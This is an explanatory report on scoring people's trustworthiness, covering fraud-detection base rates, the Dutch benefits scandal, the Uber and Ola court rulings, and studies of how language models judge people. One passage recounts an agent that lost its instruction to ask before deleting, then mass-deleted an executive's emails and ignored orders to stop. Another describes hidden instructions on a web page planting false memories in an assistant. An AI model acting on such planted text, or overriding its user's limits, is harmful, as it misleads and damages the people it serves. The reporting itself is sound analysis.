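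Verified access is another way to restrict service, in which a developer unlocks a sensitive capability, such as advanced help with finding security flaws, only for people who have proved their identity or profession. The developer doesn't need to rate anyone's conduct. A security researcher who opened an account yesterday could qualify, and years of good conduct wouldn't exempt a user from showing identification. Past conduct matters only if the developer also checks how applicants have used the service, or withdraws access from those who misuse it.

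## What do fraud and platform trust systems show about scoring people?

Banks, shops and online platforms were scoring customers long before AI developers began flagging misuse. Their experience shows that scores can prevent large losses, but also that most of the people a system flags may be honest. The harm to honest people depends largely on what happens after they are flagged.

### From signal to decision

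Suppose the householder orders a €200 valve from an online shop. A typical fraud system works in five steps:

1. The shop collects signals, such as the age of the account, the device, earlier payment disputes and any mismatch between the billing and delivery addresses.
2. A model turns the signals into a score. A simple model adds points for each warning sign. A more complex one learns the weights from past orders that turned out to be honest or fraudulent.
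3. The shop compares the score with a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more fraud but flags more honest customers.
4. The shop accepts the order, asks for more proof, holds the delivery or closes the account.
5. Staff review doubtful cases, and their decisions become new examples for the model.

The last step can bias the model, because the shop learns the truth only about orders it accepts or investigates. If it refuses everyone who resembles the householder, it never finds out that most of them would have paid.

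The beta formula uses only a party's own past dealings, but fraud and credit scores often use other people's too. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the privacy think tank FPF, describes how the German credit bureau SCHUFA groups people with similar characteristics and predicts each person's conduct from the group's. Someone who has never missed a payment can therefore get a poor score because similar people have missed theirs.

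The case for these systems is that fraud is expensive and staff can't examine every payment. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, reported in its *Annual Fraud Report 2025* that banks stopped £1.45 billion of unauthorised payment fraud in 2024, about 67% of what criminals tried to take. This is the industry's own figure and covers all of the banks' security, so it doesn't show how much the scores contributed. Scores also spare most honest customers from having to prove who they are. The EU's ban on social scoring allows fraud detection that uses relevant data and responds proportionately.

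### Why most flags can be wrong

A hypothetical platform has 100,000 accounts, of which 1 per cent are fraudulent. Its system catches 90 per cent of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones. It therefore flags 900 of the 1,000 fraudulent accounts and 4,950 of the 99,000 honest ones. Only about 15 per cent of the 5,850 flagged accounts are fraudulent.

This happens because honest accounts are so much more common. The base rate is the share of accounts that are fraudulent before anyone looks at a score. If b is the base rate, d the share of fraud that the system catches and f the share of honest accounts that it wrongly flags, then

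share of flags that are correct = bd / [bd + (1 − b)f]

The same system gives very different results in different populations:

| Base rate | Fraudulent accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |

If 1 per cent of accounts are fraudulent, the platform would have to cut the share of honest accounts it wrongly flags from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent for half its flags to be correct.

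A flag is still useful evidence. A flagged account has a 15 per cent chance of being fraudulent, compared with 1 per cent for accounts overall and about 0.1 per cent for accounts without a flag. That justifies looking more closely at flagged accounts, but not closing them all.

Suppose the platform instead asks flagged customers to confirm their identity through their bank. If 98 per cent of the honest customers pass and 80 per cent of the fraudsters fail, the results change as follows:

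| | Ban every flagged account | Ban only those who fail the check |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent accounts stopped | 900 | 720 |
| Fraudulent accounts missed | 100 | 280 |
| Honest customers banned | 4,950 | 99 |
| Share of bans that are correct | 15% | 88% |

The check lets more fraud through but wrongly bans 98 per cent fewer people. Whether that is a good trade depends on the costs. At invented prices of €200 per fraud, €100 per wrongful ban and €1 per check, banning everyone without the check does €315,000 more harm than good, while the check leaves a net benefit of about €128,000. A person who loses their livelihood loses far more than €100, which makes an automatic ban even harder to justify.

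The check works because it produces new evidence. A reviewer who sees only the score cannot tell the 900 fraudsters from the 4,950 honest customers.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Netherlands covers part of families' childcare costs, up to 96 per cent for poorer families. It pays in advance and calculates the exact amount later, so a family can end up owing money without having cheated. Officials at the Dutch tax authority had to review cases without knowing why the system had selected them.

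In 2013 the authority introduced a "risk classification model" to find incorrect applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains how it worked. The developers compared past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect and chose several dozen risk factors. An application got points for each factor it matched, and the total was its risk score. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials. It also suspended those families' payments immediately, before anyone had established a mistake.

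One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and people without it got higher risk scores. The government argued that this didn't amount to using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty International rejected that argument because citizenship directly affected the score. In any case, applicants couldn't improve that part of their score by behaving well.

The model looked for errors, but officials could label a parent a fraudster however small the error was. The authority could reclaim everything it had paid and stop future payments because of a missing signature on a childcare contract or a late contribution to the fees. The bill could easily reach tens of thousands of euros. If a parent with a fraud label had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the authority automatically added a finding of intent or gross negligence, which barred the parent from repaying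 in instalments. Poorer families received larger benefits, so they often faced larger bills.

The authority also had to seize enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection. This rewarded officials for recovering money whether or not the accusation was right. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer, so mistakes were almost impossible to correct.

Officials also searched for suspects by nationality, separately from the model. After an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Even if everyone in the alert had committed fraud, the authority had no reason except nationality to suspect at least 97 per cent of the people it investigated.

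The tax administration also kept a general register of fraud signals, drawn from its own records and from reports by other authorities and third parties. According to FPF, the Dutch data protection authority found that this register had no legal basis and no sufficiently defined purpose.

The affair became public in 2018. Tens of thousands of parents had been falsely accused, and some families lost their homes or broke up. The Dutch Cabinet resigned in January 2021. The score was only one cause. Amnesty International also blames harsh rules, rigid readings of the law and officials who ignored warnings. If a high score had led to a phone call and help with the form, the same model would have done far less damage, although its use of citizenship would still have been discriminatory.

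Compensating the victims led to errors in the opposite direction. The government promised each victim at least €30,000 and eventually compensated 44,000 people. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said at least 20,000 of those people weren't victims. The government had accepted their claims because it believed the authority had stopped their benefits without sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond. Records showed that many had received such letters, but the politicians in charge blocked the use of those records, partly because they feared appearing to distrust parents again. The finance ministry replied that nobody could know the true number without reassessing every file.

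The legal consequences are still unfolding. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions, cites a Hague District Court judgment published in November 2026 that holds the state liable for harm to an affected parent's children.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

Private companies have made similar mistakes. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that drivers from Britain and Portugal had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. EU data protection law restricts when software alone can make decisions that seriously affect people, so the court had to decide whether humans had really been involved.

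BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes how Uber's software searched for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, after which two members of a risk team made the final decision. Uber's internal protocols required the team to consider other facts besides the software's findings.

The court didn't accept this account for three of the four drivers. Uber hadn't shown how its staff had influenced the decisions, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, the staff worked remotely in Krakow, and Uber didn't make their qualifications clear. The court concluded that their review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, notes that the ruling overturned a lower court's finding that humans had been meaningfully involved.

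The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account. An interview gives the reviewer evidence that the score doesn't contain, as the bank check does in the earlier example. Two people who only confirm the software's result add very little, even if the company's protocols are carefully written.

These findings were about how Uber made its decisions, so they don't show whether the three drivers had cheated. Uber maintained that its process included meaningful human review and said the rulings concerned only a few drivers, whose accounts it had closed between 2018 and 2020.

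Uber and Ola also argued that explaining their systems would reveal trade secrets and help cheats avoid detection. A fraudster who knows the exact rules can stay just inside them, but the court found that this risk didn't justify withholding everything. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, explains that the companies had to disclose the factors they used and the general weight of each, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. A company can disclose this much without publishing its thresholds.

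Metikoš criticises the court for limiting this right to fully automated decisions. A score may decide a case in practice even if a human signs it off, and the person affected then needs an explanation just as much. The Austrian data protection authority had read the same law more broadly in 2020.

Ola's drivers had asked about a "fraud probability score" and an "earnings profile" that Ola kept on each of them. According to TaxiPoint, Ola used both in automated decisions about work and fares. A high fraud score could therefore reduce a driver's income without a formal accusation that the driver could appeal. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists calculating these scores among the processes that the court treated as automated decisions. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Ola had to give the drivers enough information to understand or challenge such decisions. The case was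 about access to the scores and didn't test how well they predicted fraud.

The drivers did not get an explanation immediately after winning. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had failed to comply and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

### Scores that customers don't know about

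Ola's drivers at least knew which company was scoring them, but shoppers often don't, because many businesses buy their scores from specialist firms. In the 2019 *New York Times* article *I Got Access to My Secret Consumer Score*, Kashmir Hill described one such firm, Sift, which rates how trustworthy customers are for other businesses. Sift had only recently begun to give people their files on request. Hill's file was more than 400 pages long and included years of food orders and private messages to Airbnb hosts. Hill also named the Retail Equation, which helps shops such as Best Buy and Sephora decide whether to accept a return.

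Pooling data in this way helps catch fraud. If a thief uses a stolen card once in each of twenty shops, only a firm that sees all twenty payments will notice the pattern. But pooling also spreads mistakes. Suppose the householder returns three valves because the plumber measured the pipe wrongly. A returns score could treat this as abuse, and other shops that use the same firm might then refuse the householder's returns too. The householder can't explain what happened without knowing that the score exists.

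### When records reduce discrimination

Getting rid of records can also be unfair, because people who know nothing about a stranger's conduct may judge by appearance or background instead. *Reputation offsets trust judgments based on social biases among Airbnb users* (Abrahao et al., 2017) studied this with an investment game in which 8,906 Airbnb users decided how much to entrust to strangers with different profiles. People tend to trust those who resemble them, but a good reputation significantly increased trust between people who were different. Data from a million real stays and requests on the platform provided supporting evidence.

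The experiment shows that a good record can help someone overcome other people's prejudice. It doesn't show that the ratings themselves are fair, since a prejudiced guest can leave a lower rating. A newcomer with no ratings doesn't get this protection.

In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr studied the opposite change, after New Jersey and New York City stopped employers from asking about criminal records on job application forms. They sent about 15,000 applications from fictitious young men before and after the change, varying the applicants' race and criminal record. Among employers that had asked about records, white applicants received 7 per cent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the question was removed and 43 per cent more afterwards. Employers who could no longer ask probably assumed that Black applicants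 were more likely to have a record.

The question about criminal records seriously harmed people with convictions, though. Employers that asked it were 63 per cent more likely to call an applicant without a record than one with a record. Removing it helped some applicants with convictions but hurt Black applicants without them. A criminal record is very different from a shop's note about late payment, so these figures can't predict what would happen if AI agents kept no records of people. They do show that withholding information about conduct doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

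The Dutch model and the Airbnb ratings had opposite effects partly because the model counted citizenship against applicants whatever they had done, while the ratings gave users evidence about the individual. If an assistant's notes on a plumber cover only completed jobs, they may protect a good plumber from a customer's prejudice, but adding a prediction based on the plumber's nationality or neighbourhood would bring that prejudice back.

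### When the customer is an AI agent

Fraud systems trained on data from human shoppers can easily misclassify an agent. If the householder's assistant compares fifty valves in a second and orders from a data centre abroad, it may look like a criminal's program. Shops therefore need to know whether an agent is genuine and whom it represents.

The card network Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. An approved agent signs its requests cryptographically and can tell the shop whether its user already has an account there. The shop can then treat the agent's order as one from a known customer and consider that customer's history.

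崔 (2026), in *当智能体自主行动，信任机制怎么建* (roughly, "How to build trust when agents act on their own"), describes APASS, a more extensive system that the Chinese payments company Ant Group launched in September 2026. APASS records the identities of the registered agent, the copy currently running, and the person or organisation responsible for it. Before a payment, it checks the agent's identity and authority. During the payment, it looks for unusual behaviour or departures from the user's instructions. Afterwards, it keeps evidence so investigators can work out who was responsible.

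APASS therefore makes it technically possible to hold an agent's conduct against its principal, but the article doesn't report whether Ant does this. It does give an example of why doing so automatically would be unfair. In February 2026, a company executive told an agent to ask before deleting or archiving any email. During a long task, the agent's software condensed its working memory and lost that instruction. The agent began deleting emails in bulk and didn't stop when the executive told it to. A system that couldn't distinguish the executive's actions from the agent's would have counted the deletions against the executive.

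The same could happen to the householder if the assistant keeps ordering valves in the wrong size and sending them back. If the returns score followed the householder, they would be penalised for a software fault, even after switching to a better assistant. But if no record followed the person behind an agent, someone banned by a shop for using stolen cards could return through a new agent. A shop could avoid both problems by recording payment fraud against the person who authorised it and ordering errors against the assistant or its developer. It would first have to find out who caused each problem, which takes the kind of investigation that the Dutch tax authority and Uber failed to carry out.

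## How well do language models judge whether a person can be trusted?

How well a language model judges people depends largely on the text it is given. In one test on parole hearings, a strong model predicted rearrest better than a conventional scoring model. But models do only slightly better than chance at telling from words alone whether somebody is lying.

Banks and shops can check their scoring models against past cases, but a general-purpose agent can judge people without such a check. The householder's assistant might read the plumber's emails, a quote and three online reviews, and conclude that the plumber is reliable. That conclusion comes from the language model's general training, and usually nobody has measured how often such conclusions are right.

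### Reacting to a description

Valeria Lerman and Yaniv Dover ran 43,200 simulations for *A closer look at how large language models 'trust' humans*, published in *Proceedings of the Royal Society A*. They described a person to each of five models and measured how much the model would trust that person. The five scenarios involved a manager, a loan, a donation, a trip guide and a babysitter. They compared the models with human participants.

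The descriptions varied the person's age, gender and religion, as well as three qualities that psychologists use to explain trust. These are competence (the ability to do the job), benevolence (goodwill towards whoever is relying on the person) and integrity (keeping to principles such as honesty).

The models gave different ratings for high and low levels of all three qualities, and the differences were much larger than in people's ratings. In the manager scenario, the models' ratings were 3.58 points higher for high competence than for low, compared with 1.57 points for the human participants. Age, gender and religion also affected the models' ratings more than people's. Results varied between models, and in some cases neither the three qualities nor the demographic details predicted the ratings well. Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People* describes the models'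 judgement as more rigid and less nuanced than human judgement.

A stronger reaction isn't necessarily worse, because the prompt stated the person's competence as a fact, and anyone who fully believes that should react strongly. The human participants may have reacted less strongly because they know that descriptions can be wrong. The demographic effects are harder to excuse, because the ratings differed between people whose descriptions were otherwise the same.

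The experiment shows how models weigh qualities they have been told about, but not whether they can detect those qualities in a real person. An assistant has to infer the plumber's competence from an apology for lateness or a review that a rival may have written. *LLM4Trust* (2026), which has a similar limit, tested whether models could work out levels of trust from the relationships in a network. The best combinations of model and prompt were almost always right, but the test measured reasoning about trust and provides little evidence about anyone's conduct.

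### Predictions checked against outcomes

A few studies have compared models' predictions with what people went on to do. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, used records of about 396,000 loans from the American lender LendingClub. They set aside 20 per cent of the loans as a test set, gave three small open models 21 facts about each of these loans, and asked for the probability that the borrower would repay. They compared the models' predictions with those of LightGBM, a standard statistical method, which they had trained on the remaining loans.

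Given one borrower who repaid and one who didn't, LightGBM would rank the one who repaid higher 73 per cent of the time. The language models would do so 67, 65 and 61 per cent of the time, and a coin toss 50 per cent. Averaging LightGBM with the best language model gave 70 per cent, so adding the language model didn't improve on LightGBM alone.

Even those results depended partly on an existing score, because the 21 facts included the lender's own risk grade, which influenced all three language models more than the borrower's income, debts or loan size did. But the models were small even for 2025 and had no training on loan outcomes, so a current model might do better.

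In *Computational Clinical Judgment*, Laqueur and Copus (2026) had seven language models read transcripts of 113 parole hearings and assess the risk of rearrest. They compared the results with those of a statistical model trained on 4,000 cases with 91 administrative variables. GPT-5 beat the statistical model without any special training on arrests. With only 113 hearings, a few different outcomes could change the ranking, but this is the closest available test to what an assistant does when it reads somebody's messages.

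Language models probably judge people better when they can read text than when they have only the usual recorded facts. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) found that AI measurements of written exchanges in a low-security correctional facility helped predict reoffending where other data were sparse. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) found that earlier models, given only recorded facts, predicted reoffending no better than people or the commercial risk tool COMPAS. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), a model's predictions about defendants added nothing to what the recorded facts already explained, even though those facts predicted little themselves.

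A model can predict well and still give a bad explanation for its prediction. GPT-5's stated reasons in the parole study did not reliably explain its predictions. In tests by AlMarri and colleagues, one model's explanation was that heavy debt relative to income made repayment less likely, but at high debt levels its own estimates moved in the opposite direction. If the plumber asked why the assistant had marked them down, the assistant might give a sensible-sounding reason that had little to do with the real cause.

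### Honesty and character

Much of what an assistant reads about a stranger is the stranger's own account. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested whether four models could spot lies in 700 statements that the researchers knew to be true or false. The statements came from hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. Across 39,200 judgements, the models were right 54.6 per cent of the time, about as often as people are.

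Each model's instructions included one of seven theories of deception. Accuracy varied little between theories, from 51 to 59 per cent, but the share of statements judged truthful varied widely. Models given truth-default theory, which holds that people are mostly honest, judged 88 per cent of statements truthful. Models given the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details that others could check, judged only 32 per cent truthful. A developer who adds a paragraph about spotting liars to an assistant's instructions could therefore make it much more suspicious without making it more accurate.

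If half the statements were true, the overall figures imply that the models judged false about 46 per cent of the lies and 37 per cent of the truths, so a verdict of "lying" is very weak evidence. If one plumber in ten lies about why a job overran, that verdict raises the chance that a particular plumber is lying from 10 per cent to about 12 per cent.

Language models also find it hard to judge character. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three models on interviews in which American adults described recent experiences, and compared the models' personality ratings with the adults' own. The highest correlation for any question was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy", which means that the model's ratings accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Yet one model's ratings barely changed across three runs, so getting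 the same rating twice from an assistant would not give a user good reason to trust it.

*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026) reports much better results from spoken or written streams of thought and daily video diaries. Its models' ratings matched people's self-ratings about as closely as ratings from people who know them do. The kind of text may explain some of the difference. But both studies relied on self-ratings, which don't show how someone behaves, such as whether a plumber finishes jobs. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*, the more favourable study also didn't test whether results differed by age, gender or race.

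Asking several models won't necessarily correct one model's mistake, because they may all err in the same direction. In *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, a pilot study on invented cases, the models agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but they also gave consistently higher risk scores.

### When background and style change the answer

According to research summarised in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), models infer users' race, gender, age, income or disability from what they write, and then draw on stereotypes in their answers. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) had models decide how much to return to the investor in a trust game. The amount varied with how the investor was described, and stereotypes about such people's warmth and competence accounted for 81 per cent of the variation.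 The amount returned measures how fairly the model treats people, which may differ from how much it trusts them.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) examines how AI systems decide real consumer complaints against American financial firms. Two language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, education, social status and location, with instructions to keep every fact. Three AI systems then decided whether the writer should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

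In the main test, on 1,000 complaints, writers who sounded older, college-educated or better off did slightly better on average, with gaps of less than half a percentage point in how often they got money. All three systems responded at least 49 times as strongly to changes in the relevant facts as to changes in style.

The way a complaint was written could matter a lot to an individual. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6 and 6.3 per cent of the time. With GPT-5 mini, 23 per cent of complaints won money in some styles but not in others. Some rewrites accidentally changed a relevant fact, but the inconsistency remained when Priest excluded those that two checking models had flagged. Most of the inconsistency came from small differences in wording that were unrelated to the writer's apparent background and could help or hurt anyone.

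Priest also tried rewriting every complaint into one plain style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o mini's education gap by 94 per cent and its status gap by 87 per cent. In another system, it reversed two gaps, so younger-sounding and less educated writers did better. The rewriting did not clearly make either system's individual decisions more consistent.

Models also favour text that other models wrote. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had models choose between pairs of products, academic papers or films, where a human had described one item and a language model the other. The models picked the item with the AI-written description more often than human judges did, so better writing doesn't fully explain the preference. A plumber who writes their own quotes could lose jobs to one who has a chatbot write them, even though the style of a quote doesn't affect the quality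 of the work.

### How a stored judgement goes wrong

If the assistant misreads an email, the mistake may affect only that task, unless the assistant saves its conclusion, in which case the mistake can influence every later decision, including how the assistant reads new evidence.

*The Personalization Trap* (2025) is the closest to a direct test of this. It tested 15 models on questions about emotions in described situations, with and without a stored profile of the user. The profile significantly changed the results of 11 models, nearly always for the worse, and the effect varied with the user's demographic details. This shows that stored text about a person can distort a model's answers to questions it should have no bearing on. The profiles contained no judgments of anyone's reliability, so the study doesn't measure how strongly a note such as "plumber unreliable" would affect how a model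 interprets what it reads next.

The effect on a score could be large. Suppose the plumber does four jobs that are clearly good, one that is clearly bad, and five that a customer could see either way, such as a repair that ran late because a part was missing. Under the beta formula, an assistant with a good first impression counts the doubtful five as good and gives a score of 10/12, or 0.83, while one with a bad first impression counts them as bad and gives 5/12, or 0.42. The plumber's conduct was the same in both cases, and both scores appear to rest on evidence from ten jobs.

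An assistant can record hearsay as fact in a similar way. A neighbour emails the householder, "Someone told me that plumber overcharges," and the assistant saves "plumber overcharges" without noting that the claim was secondhand. Some of the ChatGPT notes that Dash and colleagues checked also had little or no support. If three assistants then report the same rumour to a pooled reputation system, it counts as three complaints. The score of a plumber with eight good jobs would fall from 0.90 to 0.69, even if the plumber had never overcharged anyone.

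Someone can also plant a false memory on purpose, using hidden instructions like those Rehberger tested on ChatGPT. A rival could hide an instruction on a review page for any agent reading it to remember that the plumber takes deposits and disappears. Months later the assistant would recall the accusation as fact, and the householder would have no reason to connect it with the review page.

### What a fair test would look like

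A fair test would use real people, with the kind of messages and records an assistant sees, and compare the model's judgements with what those people did afterwards. The outcomes would have to be too recent to appear in the model's training data. The researchers would also need to compare the model with human readers and with a simple method, such as the beta formula, which uses only counts of good and bad jobs, all working from the same histories. If the model can't predict better than the formula, it isn't worth the extra risk of prejudice.

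A test of these judgements should check the model's probabilities as well as its accuracy. If the model gives people an 80 per cent chance of keeping an appointment, about 80 per cent of them should keep it. The test should also use a realistic mix of honest and dishonest people, because even a good system wrongly flags many people when cheats are rare. Priest recommends measuring gaps between groups separately from inconsistency towards individuals, because fixing one may not reduce the other. For an assistant with memory, the test should also run over many dealings and include some false notes, to see whether the assistant corrects them when it receives later evidence.

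The outcomes can also mislead. If the householder supervises every plumber whom the assistant marks as doubtful and the jobs go well, the marks look wrong, even though the supervision may have prevented problems. Zhang and Coston (2026) study this problem in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, using child welfare, healthcare and employment, where helping people changes the outcomes that a predictive model later learns from. One solution is to use only the cases in which nobody intervened. This works if the records include everything that influenced both the decision to intervene and the outcome, and if some people of every kind went without intervention.

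Developers who ask a language model to write the analysis need to spell this out. Zhang and Coston had 11 models write code for such predictions. Without a hint, the five newest models handled the problem correctly in 78 per cent of the employment tasks, but in only 23 per cent of the child-welfare tasks and 2 per cent of the healthcare tasks. More than half of their child-welfare answers included the problem in the explanation but did not handle it in the code. With full instructions, the success rate across the models rose to between 99 and 100 per cent.

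## Why is scoring people condemned, and do the objections hold?

Many people would object to an assistant scoring plumbers even if it could predict perfectly which ones would turn up on time. Critics argue that scores expose private information, reduce people to predictions, control their behaviour, preserve old mistakes and leave them no way to answer. These objections are strong against hidden scores that carry over from one part of a person's life to another, but much weaker against a customer's own notes on a plumber's work.

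### China's social credit system

China does not give every citizen a single score that decides their place in society, but much of the alarm about scoring people comes from the belief that it does so using cameras and internet surveillance. Brussee explains in *China's social credit score* that the system is fragmented, makes little use of digital technology and deals mainly with businesses. It dates from the early 2000s and was partly modelled on credit scores such as Germany's SCHUFA. Asia Society's *'The Confusion is a Feature, not a Bug!'* describes the system as mostly a central collection of administrative data.

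The most serious consequences for individuals come from blacklists. Chinese courts publish a list of people who fail to comply with judgments, such as debtors who refuse to pay. People are listed because of a court case, not a score, and according to Beijing Review they face limits on travel, employment and financial services.

Some Chinese cities tried scoring their residents in the 2010s. Suining reportedly deducted points for petitioning the government and for online comments, and Rongcheng for littering and jaywalking. Suzhou planned penalties for missed reservations and cheating in online games. Official media criticised many of these schemes, usually because they restricted people's legal rights or tracked behaviour unrelated to credit.

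In 2019, China's central government told cities they couldn't use scores to penalise citizens. Rongcheng made its scheme voluntary in 2021 and kept only the rewards. Brussee compares the surviving schemes to airline loyalty programmes and says few people use them. Adam Knight, a researcher at Leiden University, told The Wire China (2023) that China was in a "post-social credit era".

Cities that scored people treated some groups differently from others. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System* summarises a 2024 study by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas of one local scheme. The scheme monitored government employees more closely than other citizens but also gave them more rewards. Rural residents faced more penalties and had fewer chances to earn rewards.

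In March 2025, China's Communist Party and government issued a guideline that allows local governments to score individuals, but only to help decide who gets rewards. The scores may not use private information or information unrelated to credit. The guideline also requires any penalty that takes away someone's rights to have a basis in law or regulation.

But the guideline keeps the blacklists and adds new ones for areas such as the property market and the internet. People on a list of serious offenders can lose access to government funds, tax breaks and public-sector jobs. Government bodies must share credit information with one another unless there is a reason not to.

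China had not enacted a national social credit law by January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*. The latest major plan, described in Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026), concerns companies. The single citizen score is therefore a myth, but a Chinese blacklist can still extend a penalty from one part of a person's life to another.

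### Information in the wrong setting

The Chinese media's complaint about behaviour unrelated to credit resembles a theory of privacy called contextual integrity. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set it out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004). Applied to scores, the argument is:

1. People share information in settings that have their own norms about what is appropriate to share and who may receive it.
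2. Passing the information on in a way that breaks those norms violates privacy.
3. Reputation scores pass information on in this way.
4. Reputation scores therefore violate privacy.

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example that patients can appropriately discuss their physical condition with a doctor but wouldn't be expected to discuss their salary. Norms about what information is appropriate to share also cover what people do in public, so even if the whole street saw a plumber arrive late, that doesn't settle who may keep a record of it.

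Nissenbaum, in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information and the terms on which it passes. Suppose the plumber, who is the subject throughout, arrives late because a child is ill:

| | Message to the customer | Advice to a neighbour | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The plumber | The householder | Many customers' assistants |
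| Recipient | The householder's assistant | A neighbour who needs a plumber | A landlord choosing a tenant |
| Information | The child's illness | The late arrival | Average punctuality |
| Terms | To explain the delay | Advice between customers | Anyone may look it up |

The best reply is that the third premise is true of only some scores. Customers have always told their neighbours about tradespeople, so the householder's advice doesn't break a norm. The landlord's use of the score does break one, and so would telling the neighbour about the child's illness. The theory therefore limits what a record may contain and where it may go, but doesn't rule out keeping one.

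Existing norms can also be bad. If plumbers expected customers to keep quiet about dangerous work, that norm would protect plumbers and endanger customers. Nissenbaum allows for this by judging a new flow of information on whether it serves the purposes of its setting better than the old one. With AI agents, people may not agree on what the current norm is. A plumber who texts a customer has no settled expectation about whether the customer's assistant will remember the message for years.

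### A person as a prediction

Some philosophers think a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it, which they call doxastic wronging. In *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*, Rima Basu describes a dinner after a conference at which one diner mistakes another guest for a waiter. Suppose most people in the restaurant who look like that guest work there. The diner has then reasoned from accurate statistics, but the guest may still feel wronged.

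The objection to scoring people extends this idea:

1. People can wrong others by what they believe about them, as well as by what they do.
2. Expecting someone to behave badly because of a statistical pattern can be a wrong of this kind, even if the pattern is real.
3. A low reputation score is such an expectation.
4. A low score can therefore wrong someone before anyone acts on it.

This seems most convincing when the pattern comes from other people, as when a credit bureau predicts how someone will behave from how similar customers behaved. But Basu and fellow philosopher Mark Schroeder also give an example about a person's own past. A recovering alcoholic stays sober at a party where a colleague spills wine on them. At home, their spouse smells the wine and assumes they have been drinking. The spouse has good evidence, including the person's history, but the belief still hurts someone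 who has worked hard to change.

Other philosophers reject the first premise. According to *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, bad reasoning makes a belief unjustified, but the believer typically owes nobody an apology for it. Osborne, in *What do we epistemically owe to each other?*, argues that what people owe each other never requires them to break the ordinary rules of evidence. On this view, an assistant that weighs a plumber's record fairly does not wrong the plumber by forming a low opinion of them.

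Moral encroachment is the more modest position that a belief needs more evidence when more is at stake morally. Suppose a plumber has done one good job and three bad ones. The beta formula gives a score of 0.33, but there is still almost one chance in five that the plumber does good jobs more often than bad ones. That is enough evidence for a householder to try somebody else, but hardly enough to tell every household in town that the plumber is unreliable.

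It is also unclear whether a number in a database counts as a belief. *How can beliefs wrong* (2020) offers a version of the objection that matters more for scores. In this version, the wrong is a failure of mutual answerability, the idea that people who reason together should be open to each other's reasons. An assistant that lowers the plumber's score without asking why the job ran late treats the plumber only as something to predict. Asking first would remove much of this objection, even if the score ended up the same.

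### Rating as control

Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, both legal scholars, are among the best-known critics of scoring. Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, warn that automated systems can "launder biased and arbitrary data into powerfully stigmatizing scores". Zarsky, in *Understanding Discrimination in the Scored Society*, summarises their picture as one in which a small, powerful group makes crucial decisions about everyone else using a secret formula. The argument about control is:

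1. People who know they are being rated change their behaviour to suit the rating.
2. Whoever sets the rating rule therefore gains power over them.
3. Widely used scores concentrate this power in a few organisations that rarely have to explain their rules.
4. Widespread scoring is therefore a threat to freedom.

The rule may not even be the one the organisation intended. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron points out that programmers inevitably alter rules when they turn them into code, and that the public and the courts can't review the changes. The sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy argue in *Seeing Like a Market* (2017) that people come to see the results of scoring as morally deserved. Someone who pays more because of a low score may blame themselves instead of questioning the formula.

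One reply is that reputations are supposed to change behaviour. A plumber who arrives on time because customers talk to each other is responding to pressure, but few people would call it oppressive. The customers judge only the work they paid for, and no single customer can put the plumber out of business. Suining's scheme was different because residents could lose points for petitioning the government that kept the score.

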